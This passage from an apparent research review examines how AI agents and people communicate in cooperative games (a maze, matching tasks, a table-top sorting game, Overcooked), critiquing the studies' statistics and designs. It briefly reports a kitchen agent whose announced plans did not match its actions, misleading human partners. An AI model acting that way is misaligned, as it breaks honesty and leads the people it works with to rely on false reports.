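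The study also didn't test an agent that used the same search but ignored marks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues left it out because Chen and colleagues had already found that single-step intents were better than none. But that experiment compared silence with typed conversation, which allowed refusals and questions as well as requests, so it doesn't show how much marks help two players who can both see where they are going.

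Both players could see the treasure, a choice meant to separate coordinating moves from finding the goal. This also made the marks less important, because an agent that ignored them would still head for the right place. If only the human could see the treasure, a marked path might be the agent's best clue to where the treasure was. The agent would then have to decide whether the last marked square was the treasure or just a stop on the way.

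### When the agent leaves the marked path

Some students became frustrated when the agent seemed to ignore the paths they had marked. A wall on the agent's side may have blocked the path, the agent may have found a shortcut, or it may not have found the advantage of following the path in its 100 trials. These cases look the same to the student, who can't ask the agent which one occurred. If there was a wall, the student should mark a different route, but if the agent didn't find the advantage, marking the same route again might work.

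Chen, Zhao and colleagues propose adding natural language or a way to ask for clarification. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2026) connect language to paths in *Safe and Interpretable Multimodal Path Planning for Multi-Agent Cooperation*. A model that handles both images and text turns a partner's words into a short program for editing the agent's path, and a planner checks the program. When a person and a robot carry an object together, the robot can revise its path after each instruction. In the maze, a similar check could establish what the student needs to know, that a wall blocks the second marked square, but the agent would still need a message to tell them.

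Another proposal is to require the agent to follow the marked path whenever its walls allow. This would stop the agent from abandoning a path for a shortcut, but misunderstandings would do more harm. When students mark a closed room to show that they are trapped, an agent that only gets a bonus for following the marks can ignore them if it finds something better to do, whereas an agent required to follow them would have to walk round the room.

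## Typed sentences between a human and an agent

In the earlier version of the maze game, by Chen, Fried and Topcu, the token moves one step per turn, and each treasure is visible to only one player. Players can type anything they like, including requests, refusals and questions. A student who marked a path in the later version couldn't ask the agent why it had gone somewhere else.

### From a sentence to a move

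The agent consists of a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, and a search program. The language model turns each human message into one of the nine flags: the five moves (right, up, left, down and staying put), "accept", "reject", "inquiry" and "none". Its prompt contains six sample messages with their flags, followed by the new message. If the human types nothing, the flag is "none".

The search program is AISMCTS-F, short for "asymmetric information-set Monte Carlo tree search with flag exchange". Like IntentMCTS, it plays 100 trial games before each move, but it makes different assumptions about the human. Where IntentMCTS stores probabilities, AISMCTS-F treats every move as possible until the human refuses to make it. It keeps the refused moves in a "hidden information dictionary",

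$$\Omega : S \to 2^{A^H}$$

which lists, for each square $s$, the moves the human has refused to make there. On the human's turns in a trial game, the program chooses from $A^H \setminus \Omega(s)$, meaning all five moves except the refused ones.

After the trials, the agent makes the move it has tried most often. The human's flag has these effects:

| Flag | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| One of the five moves | Refuses if a wall blocks the move. Otherwise makes the move only if it ties for most often tried |
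| Reject | Adds its own last request to the moves the human can't make |
| Inquiry | Has the language model write an answer, but chooses its move as usual |
| Accept or none | Nothing |

The agent then looks one step further down the tree, finds the human move it tried most often after its own, and asks the human to make that move, using a fixed template such as "Can you move right?" If it has to refuse a request, it uses another template to explain that there is a wall. gpt-3.5-turbo writes only the answers to questions, in at most 30 words. It receives the token's position, the agent's move and, if the agent can see it, the treasure's position. The prompt also includes an instruction to mention possible obstacles but no information about walls, so the model can only warn about them in general terms.

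### How one refusal changes the search

Chen and colleagues illustrate the search with a small maze. The token is on a square where the agent can move down or stay put. The human has already refused to go left from this square, and to go left or down from the square below it. In the trials, the agent stays put and moves down equally often. The human asked for "down" in their last message, which breaks the tie, so the agent moves the token down.

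On the lower square, the agent's tree has three options for the human: right, up and staying put. The agent has tried "right" most often, so it asks the human to move right. Suppose the human has a wall there, types "I can't, there's a wall" and stays put. The language model turns this into the flag "reject". The flag doesn't include a direction, so the search program looks up its last request and adds "right" to the refused moves for this square.

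The agent then builds a new tree. Whenever a trial game reaches this square on the human's turn, the human can now only go up or stay put, so the agent no longer runs trials of routes in which the human goes right from here. Without the refusal, it would still expect the human to go right and might keep bringing the token back to the same square.

The agent learns about only one move from one square. It doesn't infer that the wall also blocks the move in the opposite direction, so the human may have to refuse that move later.

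The published algorithm also treats every refusal as a report of a wall. If the human replies "No, the treasure is the other way", the flag is probably "reject" again, and the agent records a wall that may not exist. If the agent has just asked for "right" and the human types "I can't go up, can you?", a "reject" flag makes the agent record a wall on the right. The algorithm never deletes an entry, even if the human later makes a move that the agent has recorded as blocked.

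The published algorithm can also record a real wall in the wrong place. Players were instructed to type their message before moving, but the agent processes it on its next turn, when the token may be on another square. If the human refuses to go right from square A and goes up to square B instead, the pseudocode records the refusal at B, where the way right may be open. If the researchers' software followed the pseudocode exactly, some of the false walls in the agent's memory would have come from correct messages, not just from human errors or misreadings.

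### What nine flags can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. However long the human's message is, a choice among nine flags carries at most

$$\log_2 9 \approx 3.2 \text{ bits}$$

to the planner. The part that affects the agent's moves is smaller still. "Accept", "none" and "inquiry" all leave the choice of move unchanged, so the planner distinguishes only seven cases, or 2.8 bits.

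The human can't tell the planner where the treasure is, however many messages they send, because no flag stands for a place. Two flags could carry 6.3 bits, exactly enough to pick out one of the maze's 81 squares. A 9×9 maze has 144 possible internal walls, so describing them all could take 144 bits, or 46 flags, while people sent the agent about nine messages per round.

Information flows more freely in the other direction:

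| | From human to agent's planner | From agent to human |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Nothing | The treasure's general direction, if the human asks and the agent can see it |
| **Constraint** | One blocked move, if the human refuses a request | One blocked move, if the human asks for it |
| **Plan** | One requested move | One requested move, after most turns |

The gap in the top row matters in rounds one, three and five, when only the human sees the treasure. The published algorithm takes the treasure's square as an input and plays each trial game until the token gets there. The paper doesn't explain what the agent aims for when it can't see the treasure. If it had no target, the trials would give it little basis for ranking moves, so ties would be common and the human's requests would decide many of its moves. In rounds two and four, the agent knows the target, so ties should be rarer and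 requests less influential.

Chen and colleagues chose flags because they expected gpt-3.5-turbo to be better at recognising a request than at deciding what to do about it. To test this, they labelled 286 snippets of conversation from human pairs with the move the speaker wanted. They used a tenth of the snippets as examples in the prompt and tested the model on the rest. It picked the right flag 74.32 per cent of the time, but predicted the player's next move only 53.31 per cent.

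The second task is harder for any reader, because a player asked to go right may have a wall there and do something else. The first figure comes from a test that covered only the five moves and used a prompt with nearly 30 examples instead of six, so it isn't the agent's accuracy during the game. Chen and colleagues didn't test how often the model recognised a refusal, although a mistake there leaves a permanent false wall.

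### The experiment with 150 people

The researchers recruited 150 people online and paired each with one kind of partner for all five rounds: another human, the talking agent, or its mute version.

| | Human partner | Talking agent | Mute agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games recorded in round one | 57 | 45 | 48 |
| Games recorded in round five | 45 | 39 | 28 |
| Messages per round (participant, partner) | 7.35, 7.34 | 9.24, 17.57 | None |
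| Average message length (participant, partner) | 14.89, 11.88 | 11.81, 25.41 | None |
| Engagement, out of 5 | 4.78 | 4.47 | 4.56 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.45 | 2.83 | 3.22 |

People needed fewer turns with the talking agent than with the mute one in every round except the fifth. Human pairs were still the most efficient. The number of turns differed significantly across the three kinds of partner (F(2, 627) = 10.53, p < 0.01), and the difference between the two agents was also significant in a follow-up test (p < 0.05).

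Those 627 degrees of freedom mean that the test used 630 rounds, although only 150 people took part. It treated rounds played by the same person as if different people had played them, which usually makes a result look more certain than it is. The F value implies that the kind of partner accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in turns. Some of the rest must come from differences between rounds, since some treasures are harder to reach than others.

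The experiment may also understate the benefit of talking, because only 58 per cent of the people with a mute partner played to the end, compared with 87 per cent of those with a talking agent. If the people who gave up were mostly the ones who were struggling, the mute agent's later results came from its more successful partners. The satisfaction ratings have a similar problem, because people gave them after the game, and many who had lost patience with the mute agent probably never rated it. The difference in satisfaction between the two agents wasn't statistically significant anyway.

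The talking agent sent almost twice as many messages as its human partner and about four times as much text. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the agent asking frequent questions to get more information. But the algorithm doesn't assess whether a question is worth asking, and it produces a request on nearly every turn, whether or not the human needs one. People still finished four of the five rounds faster with the talking agent than human pairs did, perhaps because people take longer to type.

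The human pairs may have had an advantage unrelated to the chat box. One version of the website had a button for sharing the game's link with a friend. The paper's appendix lists this button under the talking-agent condition and tips on chatting with the agent under the mute condition. The labels are probably mixed up, since players don't need chatting tips when the agent is mute. If so, some of the human pairs may have been friends, who might already have understood each other well or even talked aloud while playing.

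The tips also made the players' language less free by suggesting that they type "can you move right?" to make a request, "okay" or "sure" to agree, and "no" to refuse. Players could still type anything, but someone who followed the tips would have used little more than a list of fixed signals.

In round five, which had the long wall, human pairs did much better than either human-agent group, and the talking agent did slightly worse than the mute one. Chen and colleagues suspected that the one-step requests could explain the human pairs' lead. If a human types "Let's go to the far end of the wall, then you take us up", the agent gets at most a flag for the first step. It doesn't retain the rest, because it stores only refused moves and its own last request and builds a new tree every turn.

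That doesn't explain why the talking agent fell behind the mute one. Chen and colleagues suggest that sending messages took time, but messages don't use up turns, and the talking agent was behind on turns too. Another possible explanation is the loss of 20 of the mute agent's 48 partners, since those who remained may have been better or more patient players.

### What the mute agent was missing

The mute agent had neither the sentences nor the private information in them, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. It couldn't receive messages about the human's walls or tell the human about its own, and in rounds two and four it couldn't tell the human where the treasure was.

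The mute agent was also handicapped because its dictionary stayed empty. An agent adds an entry only when it receives a "reject" flag, and the mute agent never received one. It therefore assumed throughout the game that the human could make every move, no matter how often the human did something else. A mute agent that learned from the human's moves, as IntentMCTS does, would have been a tougher comparison.

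The researchers could test the value of sentences by replacing the chat box with nine buttons, which would send the search program the same flags without any misreadings. To test the value of reporting walls, they could keep the chat box but stop the agent from recording refusals. Players could still make requests, but the agent would no longer learn from their answers.

### What stronger models changed

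A current model can plan a route through a small maze without a separate search program. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, GPT 5.6 Sol received a list of connected squares and completed all 50 of its solo mazes by the shortest route. The mazes were 5×5, with the target five steps away. Command R, a much weaker model, completed 22 per cent of them.

GPT 5.6 Sol also used its human partner selectively. It always moved its own avatar first when that avatar was closer to the target or equally close, and it gave the human the first move in 82.5 per cent of games when the human's avatar was two steps closer. Command R's use of the human depended little on who was closer. But the models could send only a direction as advice. They also saw the whole map while the human saw only the nearby squares, so the human had no private facts about the maze to contribute. The human players were four of the paper's authors,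 so the results are descriptive at best.

Other experiments use matching games to test conversation about private information more directly. A director knows which pictures to choose and describes them to a matcher, who tries to find them in a larger set. The pictures have no obvious names, so the players have to work out what to call them.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs put 12 pictures of baskets in order in each of four rounds, while typing freely to each other. Human pairs improved from 80 per cent correct to over 90 per cent. Pairs with GPT-5.2 as director and a human as matcher started at 85 per cent but lost about 15 points per round. Pairs with a human as director and GPT-5.2 as matcher started with the lowest accuracy of any group, didn't improve, and used far more words than human pairs. An older model,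 GPT-4o, couldn't do the task.

Part of the decline had little to do with understanding a partner. After the first round, the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The researchers had also switched off the model's reasoning to get quick replies. Pairs of AI agents fell to 76.6 per cent by the last round without reasoning, but scored between 91.7 and 100 per cent in that round when it was switched on. The follow-up test with reasoning had at most two runs per setting and no human players, so it is only weak evidence that more reasoning would help AI agents paired with people.

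*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used abstract figures made of simple shapes. The 109 human participants each played with either another person or GPT-5, without knowing which, and partners took turns as director. The matcher couldn't ask questions, but both players found out after every turn whether the matcher's choice was right. Each pair went through the ten figures five times.

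| | Correct in first block | Correct in last block | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 81% | 93% | Fell from 20 to 6 |
| Human and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 by the last block |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | About 99% | Fell from 58 to 56 |

As with self-play in Hanabi, two copies of GPT-5 learned to communicate almost perfectly with each other, but that didn't make GPT-5 a good partner for a person. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while pairs of GPT-5 agents relied heavily on geometry. When GPT-5 was the director for a human partner, it was no more likely to reuse words from a description that had worked than from one that had failed.

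Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time. Its messages became as short as those of human pairs and accuracy improved slightly, but mixed pairs remained clearly less accurate than human pairs, so long messages were not the main problem. The researchers suggest that people and models may interpret the figures differently, which a prompt about style wouldn't change.

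Newer models still don't shorten their messages much unless explicitly told to. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) used the basket task again with pairs of AI agents. When told to be informative but concise, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710. Explicit instructions to shorten their descriptions cut these counts by 63 and 76 per cent respectively. GPT-5.5 still got 97.5 per cent right in the last round, but its partner was a copy of itself, and the GPT-5 results show that accuracy with a copy can be a poor guide to accuracy with human partners.

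Chat with language models can work well when players only have to agree on a choice. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people who could chat with GPT-5.2 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated with it no less than with a human. They didn't have to work out which of several similar objects, such as baskets, the other player meant.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest to the comparison missing from the maze study, because it changed what a player could see while keeping the typed chat. A helper sees a four-piece pattern and tells a worker how to build it from a set of 24 pieces. Forty people played either role, with GPT-4.1 in the other. In half the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's progress whenever the worker sent a message.

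Pairs with the picture built significantly more patterns correctly, although the amount they wrote didn't differ significantly. The picture showed the helper what the worker had done, which pairs often failed to establish through conversation alone. Players without the picture asked fewer questions and corrected each other less often, whereas human pairs without one did both more often in earlier studies. In one exchange, a person asked GPT-4.1, the helper, whether a piece was in the right place. The model replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking for a description of the pattern so far.

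People also adapted to the model's language more than it adapted to theirs. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification number because its software required the numbers to move them. Some people started using the numbers too, even though they had to remember them or ask for a list. This made their instructions precise, but it turned part of the free conversation into fixed signals.

In these systems, the same model reads the whole message and decides what to do, which avoids the nine-flag bottleneck. But a person still can't tell from a fluent reply whether the model has understood. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines the puzzle games in which the helper can't see the worker's actions. AI workers often gave vague descriptions of the piece they had chosen, sometimes just repeating the helper's ambiguous words, and gave no sign of being unsure. If a helper asks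 for "the striped piece" when there are several, and the worker replies that it has placed the striped piece, the helper has no reason to check. The maze agent's template named the requested direction, so a player with a wall there knew what to refuse.

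## What to tell the human, when, and at what cost in attention

A clear message from an agent can prevent a mistake, but the human partner has to take their attention off the game to read it. Designers therefore have to decide what the agent should tell its partner and whether it should wait to be asked.

### Asking, telling and answering

| Message | What it saves | What it demands of the receiver |
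|---|---|---|
| A question ("Where does the bear go?") | The sender doesn't have to search | Stopping their own work to reply |
| An answer | The receiver doesn't have to search | Knowing what to ask, then waiting |
| An unprompted fact ("The bear goes top left") | The receiver needs neither to search nor to ask | Reading it, even if they don't need it |
| An unprompted plan ("I'll fetch the plate") | The two players don't do the same job twice | Reading it in time, and noticing if the sender does something else |

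Of these options, only unprompted messages can help with something the receiver would never have thought to ask about, but answers have the advantage that the receiver wants them.

An agent can wait until the human has a quiet moment to share facts that hold for the whole round, but "I'll fetch the plate" only helps if the human hears it before fetching one.

### A table-top game with divided rules

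*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares asking, telling and answering in a game where every message uses up a turn. Two players sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin in each corner. Each can reach the two bins on their own side and a shared area in the middle. Four to six objects start in front of the players, and each object belongs in a particular bin.

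The players use a set of rules to work out which bin each object goes in. One rule names the bin for one object. Every other rule links two objects by placing them in the same bin, row or column, or on the same diagonal. With only four bins, a player who knows where the bear goes and how the ball relates to the bear knows where the ball goes. A game with six objects therefore needs six rules, one that names a bin and five that link objects.

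Each player gets part of the rules and isn't told which rules the other has. On each turn, a player can move an object, share a rule, ask about an object or pass. The team tries to place every object in as few turns as possible, with a limit of 30.

Players can also learn by trial and error, because the game doesn't let them put an object in the wrong bin. Suppose a player holds an object and only the partner knows where it goes. If the player knew too, placing the object would take one move when the bin is on the player's side and two when it isn't, or 1.5 on average. A player who guesses can try both nearby bins and then pass the object across, which takes 1, 2, 4 or 4 moves depending on the bin. That averages 2.75 moves, 1.25 more than if the player had known. Hearing the rule unprompted takes one turn, and asking for it takes two. Asking therefore takes longer than guessing for a single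 object, and saves time only if the answer also helps to place other objects.

Peng and colleagues tested pairs of AI agents with four different sets of abilities. The agents were small language models trained on solutions from a planning program, and each version was tested on 300 new games. In the results below, a program checked up to four possible actions per turn and chose the first that was legal, didn't repeat an earlier message and fitted what the agent could deduce.

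| What both agents could do | Success when Llama 3.1 wrote out its reasoning | Success when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell | 89% | 53% |
| Ask, but tell only when asked | 83% | 52% |
| Tell, but not ask | 65% | 40% |
| Neither | 54% | 94% |

Mute agents that acted without writing out any reasoning did best. When the other two models didn't write out their reasoning, they also did best mute. Peng and colleagues suggest that without messages to handle, these agents could focus on learning which moves were possible and trying everything.

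They also conclude that mute agents succeed without really understanding the rules, which they consider a safety risk. Their error counts give this conclusion only limited support. Without the checking program, 30 per cent of the mute agents' moves contradicted something they should have been able to work out, compared with 38 per cent for agents that could ask and tell. With the program, the figures were 21 and 20 per cent. But mute agents know fewer rules, so they have fewer to break, and they also made more wrong guesses.

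Waiting for a question can help because agents then repeat less. Without the checking program, when agents could tell but not ask, 79 per cent of the rules they shared repeated something a player had already said. The figure was 60 per cent for agents that could do both, and under 1 per cent for those that could tell only when asked.

Telling takes one turn for every fact, needed or not. Asking and answering take two turns, but only for facts the partner needs. If $q$ is the share of volunteered facts that the partner needs, telling is cheaper when

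$$1 < 2q \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The agents that could only tell were well below this threshold, since at most 21 per cent of what they shared was new. The checking program raised this share to 31 per cent, and to 61 per cent for agents that could also ask, although new rules aren't always useful. With the checking program, pairs that told only when asked took 25 per cent more steps than the best solution, and the other two kinds of talking pair took 52 per cent more than the best solution.

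An agent that only answers questions depends on a partner who asks them. When Peng and colleagues paired such an agent with one that could volunteer information but not ask for it, the pair succeeded in only 41 per cent of games. With no questions to answer, the first agent never had a chance to share its rules.

### Twelve students and four agents

Twelve college students then played nine games each. Each student played with only one kind of agent, three students per kind. The students could always ask and tell, which they did by clicking a button next to a rule or an object rather than typing.

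Every game ended in success. Students took 39 per cent more steps than the best solution when the agent could ask and tell, 41 per cent more when it could only tell, 33 per cent more when it told only if asked, and 86 per cent more when it was mute. In a game with a best solution of ten steps, that means 13 or 14 steps with a talking agent and about 19 with a mute one. Guessing was much less attractive here than the calculation for a single object suggests, perhaps because one rule often helps to place several objects.

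After each game, the students rated whether the agent's information was useful, whether it had made good use of theirs, and whether its behaviour had confused them. They rated the information especially useful when the agent shared it only when asked. But they found this agent more confusing than the ones that volunteered rules, possibly because it moved objects without first explaining what it knew. They also found the mute agent confusing, although some counted its moves as information when they rated how useful its communication was.

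Peng and colleagues conclude that people favour agents that share information unprompted, even if those agents are less efficient. The experiment is only weak evidence for this. No student met two kinds of agent or said which they would rather play with, so the "preference" is a difference between separate groups of three people in how clear they found their agent. The loss of efficiency is also uncertain, because the gaps between the three talking agents are well within the margin of error. The advantage of talking agents over the mute one is much larger.

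The conclusion is still plausible. According to *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, earlier studies found that people prefer AI teammates that communicate proactively. In that paper's own experiment, however, silent teams did best, as mentioned earlier.

### Messages in a real-time kitchen

The experiment used a version of Overcooked in which a person and an agent make burgers. Each order has a countdown. A burger earns 15, 20 or 25 points depending on its ingredients, while a missed order or a wrong dish loses 10. If nobody takes the beef off the pan in time, the pan catches fire.

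As in the standard version, only the players' plans are hidden. The three kinds of burger share ingredients, so a player who sees their partner fetch bread can't tell which burger it is for.

The person could send a message by clicking one of 11 buttons. Most of the buttons sent "We need" followed by an item, and two sent praise or criticism. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, decided about every 25 time steps whether to send a message. It wrote its own messages in fewer than ten words, usually about what it planned to do or wanted the team to do.

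The researchers randomly assigned people to four communication levels, which differed in who could send messages. Everyone played three games with each of two agents. One had a "theory of mind" module, in which the language model summarised the person's habits and apparent plans every 75 steps and suggested how the agent should adapt. The other, the plain agent, had no such module. The researchers excluded 12 people for missing data or for not really taking part, which left 68. The scores below are averages of each person's best game out of three.

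| Who could send messages | People | Average best score with the plain agent | Average best score with the theory-of-mind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the human | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Teams with two-way messages scored lowest, 13 points behind the silent teams with the plain agent and 16 points behind with the theory-of-mind agent, or roughly one burger. The paper reports that the channel had a significant effect but gives no standardised effect size. Its averages and standard deviations imply a gap of 0.52 standard deviations with the plain agent and 0.58 with the theory-of-mind agent, which is usually considered a medium effect. But the groups were small, and a simple test of silence against two-way messages would not reach significance with either agent alone (p is about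 0.14 and 0.10).

The message counts also make the result harder to interpret. Nearly everyone who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, so games in which only the human could send them were almost silent. Yet with the theory-of-mind agent, these games scored 12 points lower than games in which nobody could send messages. The buttons on the screen may have distracted people. Groups of 17 or 18 people may also differ by this much for reasons unrelated to messages.

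The failures are clearer evidence of harm. Teams with two-way messages had on average 0.77 more missed orders, wrong dishes and fires than teams where only the human could send messages (p < 0.01). People in both groups had message buttons but rarely used them, so the main difference was the agent's messages. Many participants said these were hard to pay attention to while cooking. Those who did read them said they avoided jobs the agent was already doing, but some noticed that the agent's messages didn't match its actions.

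### Behaviour counted for more than words

The theory-of-mind module didn't significantly change the scores with human partners. In an earlier test with a rule-based program as the partner, the module raised the average from 115.5 to 136 points, but each agent played only ten games. People may have adapted to both agents well enough to hide the difference.

They did feel that the agent with the module understood them better, by 0.34 standard deviations. The module had a smaller effect, 0.18, on how well they understood the agent. The paper reports that people in every group felt better understood by this agent, but its table of average ratings shows the opposite for the group where only the human could send messages (3.59 out of 5 with the module and 4.00 without).

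Participants mostly explained these judgements by pointing to what the agent did. They felt understood when it took on jobs they weren't doing, and they felt they understood it when its actions followed a pattern. An agent that cooks the beef whenever its partner is chopping lettuce communicates a division of labour without giving the partner anything to read.

### Why messages helped in one game and not in the other

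Typing can't explain the difference, because people sent messages by clicking buttons in both experiments. Clicking may have been more of a nuisance in the kitchen, where people cooked with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send a message. But they sent so few messages that sending them can't have taken much time.

The amount of hidden information is a better explanation. In the table-top game, each player knew rules that the other didn't, and learning one could prevent several wrong guesses. In the kitchen, a message could reveal only a plan, which the next few actions would often show anyway. The two experiments therefore differed in what the messages could be about, as well as in their conditions. Peng and colleagues studied communication about facts and gave players no way to state a plan, while the kitchen players had no hidden facts to share and the human had no button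 for asking a question.

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, studied messages that contained little new information in a game without a countdown. A person walks to one of four stations, and an agent has to work out which one so that it can bring the right tool. The team's score depends on how many steps this takes. One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, a second could see this by clicking a button, and a third couldn't see it.

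The information didn't measurably help or harm the 279 participants. The three groups hardly differed in the number of steps (p = 0.97) or the time they took (p = 0.93), and their ratings of their own workload didn't differ significantly (p = 0.24).

The agent's rule for updating its beliefs suggests why. Whenever the person steps away from a station, the agent multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If only two stations are left and they are equally likely, one step away from the first raises the second to

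$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.05} \approx 95.2\%$$

The agent commits to a station at 95 per cent, so a single step is enough. A person who had noticed this pattern could predict the display. If the display showed a wrong guess, the person could correct it only by walking, which they were already doing.

Time pressure could explain why messages in the kitchen might do harm as well as fail to help. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) uses the same kind of kitchen with steps of a quarter of a second, so someone who spends two seconds reading a message loses eight steps. In the table-top game, the objects stay where they are while the player reads. Amitai and colleagues' game also had no countdown, and its display of possible stations added no workload. This fits the explanation, although such a display may also be easier to take in than a sentence.

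The messages also differed in quality. The rules in the table-top game were true, exact and valid until the end. The kitchen agent's messages briefly described its intentions, but one part of the system wrote them while another chose the actions. If the agent announces that it will cook the beef, the person therefore avoids the beef, and the agent then makes a lettuce burger, the team would have done better without the message.

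A slow model makes this worse, because a message can be out of date by the time it arrives. In the kitchen, the agent followed fixed rules between calls to the language model. It carried out the model's suggestions only if a stated condition still held, such as there being a fire to put out, but the paper describes no such condition for messages.

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* uses another Overcooked kitchen, where players act about three times a second. Because language models can be too slow for this, its agent splits the work. A larger model, GPT-3.5, interprets the human's instructions and writes the replies. A smaller one chooses among 21 jobs, such as "chop lettuce", and a script turns each job into movements. If the human says "Chop 3 tomatoes" and later "one more", the larger model uses the earlier instruction to work out what "one"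 refers to. The smaller model acts on the human's original words until that interpretation is ready.

Teams with this agent scored about 50 per cent higher than teams with agents that lacked one of its parts, and people preferred it to the others. People could talk to all the agents, so the result shows that an agent's design can matter a lot when the channel stays the same, but not whether talking helped. Some of the gain may have come from faster cooking rather than better replies.

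Two newer projects deal with the same delay. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) includes a cooking simulator in which the user continues with planned actions while the assistant prepares its advice. The advice can arrive up to 30 steps late, at 1.2 seconds per step, and the simulated kitchen may have changed by then. Because the users are also simulated, this can test whether advice still fits the situation but not how distracting a person would find it. *DigitalCoach* (2026) describes a spoken coach for people learning to use software. In a pilot test with two people, Gemini 3.1 Pro replied so slowly that its instructions often no longer matched what they were doing.

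It is easier to explain why messages didn't help in the kitchen game than why they might have lowered scores, which would require that they distracted players or sometimes misled them. Participants complained of both, but the drop in scores is too uncertain to say how much either mattered. Hiding the orders from one of the players would test whether messages help more when there are facts to share. Pausing the game whenever a message arrived would test whether time pressure matters, although the researchers point out that pausing can itself affect workload.

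*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* builds on the kitchen experiment but doesn't replicate it. Its stated aims concern how well a new agent performs in real time and with people, not how communication levels compare. The kitchen and table-top experiments both used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer agents might write better messages and send them sooner.

### Speaking instead of typing

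Speech would let people keep their hands on the controls and their eyes on the game, which matters most in fast games. In many shooting games, players direct AI companions with hotkeys or a wheel of commands such as "attack" and "retreat". *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) replaces these fixed signals with ordinary language in the shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. A player can say "take cover behind that tree", and the companion replies aloud.

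*EMIP* (2026) is a platform on which a person and an agent can speak at the same time and while moving. In one example, the person collects logs and makes planks while the agent explains how much material a bridge needs. If the agent typed the explanation instead, the person would have to stop working to read it.

Listening takes time and attention. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a ten-word message lasts four seconds, or 16 steps in a cooking game where each step lasts a quarter of a second. A person can glance at a written message and skip the rest, or reread it later, but has to follow a spoken message at the speaker's pace and can't go back to it afterward.

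None of this shows that speech improves a team's score. In the kitchen with the three-part agent, people could also pause the game to type, so we can't attribute the 50 per cent gain to speech. A study that replaced typing with voice in that kitchen would also have to remove the pause, or it would change the time pressure as well as the form of the message.

*An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (2025) cites earlier research in which people trusted both humans and chatbots more when they communicated by voice than by text. Voice could help if people ignore good advice, but it could also lead them to rely on a companion that says one thing and does another.

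### When to interrupt

An agent that can speak at any time needs a way to decide when to stay silent. The software coach in *DigitalCoach* checks in unprompted every 20 seconds. A fixed interval is easy to program, but the timing doesn't depend on whether the person is stuck or in the middle of something difficult. The kitchen agent could decide at each opportunity that no message was necessary.

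By default, agents such as the one in the typed maze game tend to talk more than people do. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, the AI also communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates. This doesn't show that people wanted that much information.

*CollabBench* (2026), which evaluates AI assistants in Overcooked, instructs its evaluator to count three things as faults: unnecessary messages, missed opportunities to communicate, and mismatches between what the assistant writes and what it does. The evaluator also receives a profile of the human player, because a message that one person finds helpful may annoy another.

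Letting people request information avoids interrupting them. In Amitai and colleagues' game, one group saw the agent's beliefs only when they clicked a button. How often they clicked was unrelated to their performance or satisfaction. In a pilot interview, one person described saving the button for when it was really needed, even though using it carried no penalty. Requests work less well for urgent facts, because a cook who hasn't noticed a fire won't ask about it.

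### Team scores and people's impressions

People can like or trust a partner more without playing any better with it. Amitai and colleagues describe an experiment by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues in which people and robots worked together on remote handling tasks. Sharing intentions increased trust and made the collaboration seem better, but didn't significantly improve performance. Le Guillou and colleagues also found that people trusted AI agents more when the agents communicated their intentions, with no matching gain in performance.

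The value of the extra trust depends on how reliable the agent is. People who trust a reliable agent more may spend less time checking its work, and a longer experiment might show a gain. If the agent often abandons its announced plans, the extra trust would make mistakes more likely.

The title of Amitai and colleagues' paper states that sharing the agent's beliefs improves how people perceive the collaboration, but satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.11). The claim rests on written answers, which the researchers sorted into themes with ChatGPT and one of them then checked. In these answers, 36 per cent of people who couldn't see the agent's beliefs expressed confusion about its behaviour, and 49 per cent of those who always could described deliberately trying to influence it. Seeing the beliefs may have made the agent easier to understand, but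 people didn't finish games faster.

In the kitchen experiment, the group with two-way messages scored lowest but didn't think worse of the agent. On a five-point scale, they rated its skill at 4.25 with the theory-of-mind module and 4.38 without it, compared with 4.22 and 4.11 in the silent group. The groups also gave almost identical ratings of how fluently they worked with the agent. A designer relying on these ratings would have seen no reason to remove the messages.

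Performance scores also don't always reflect whether people feel interrupted. In a study by Mannem and colleagues, which Amitai and colleagues also describe, a robot asked people about their intentions. The researchers measured no loss of performance, but people experienced the questions as interruptions.

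## Talk between players whose interests differ

When players have different payoffs, the receiver of a message has to consider what the sender stands to gain from it, and may not believe even an honest sender.

Whether a message is believable depends on the players' payoffs, even when sending it doesn't directly change them. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that economists have tended to assume, wrongly, either that talk generally leads to an efficient result or that nobody should believe it because it has no direct effect on payoffs.

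### When a costless promise is believable

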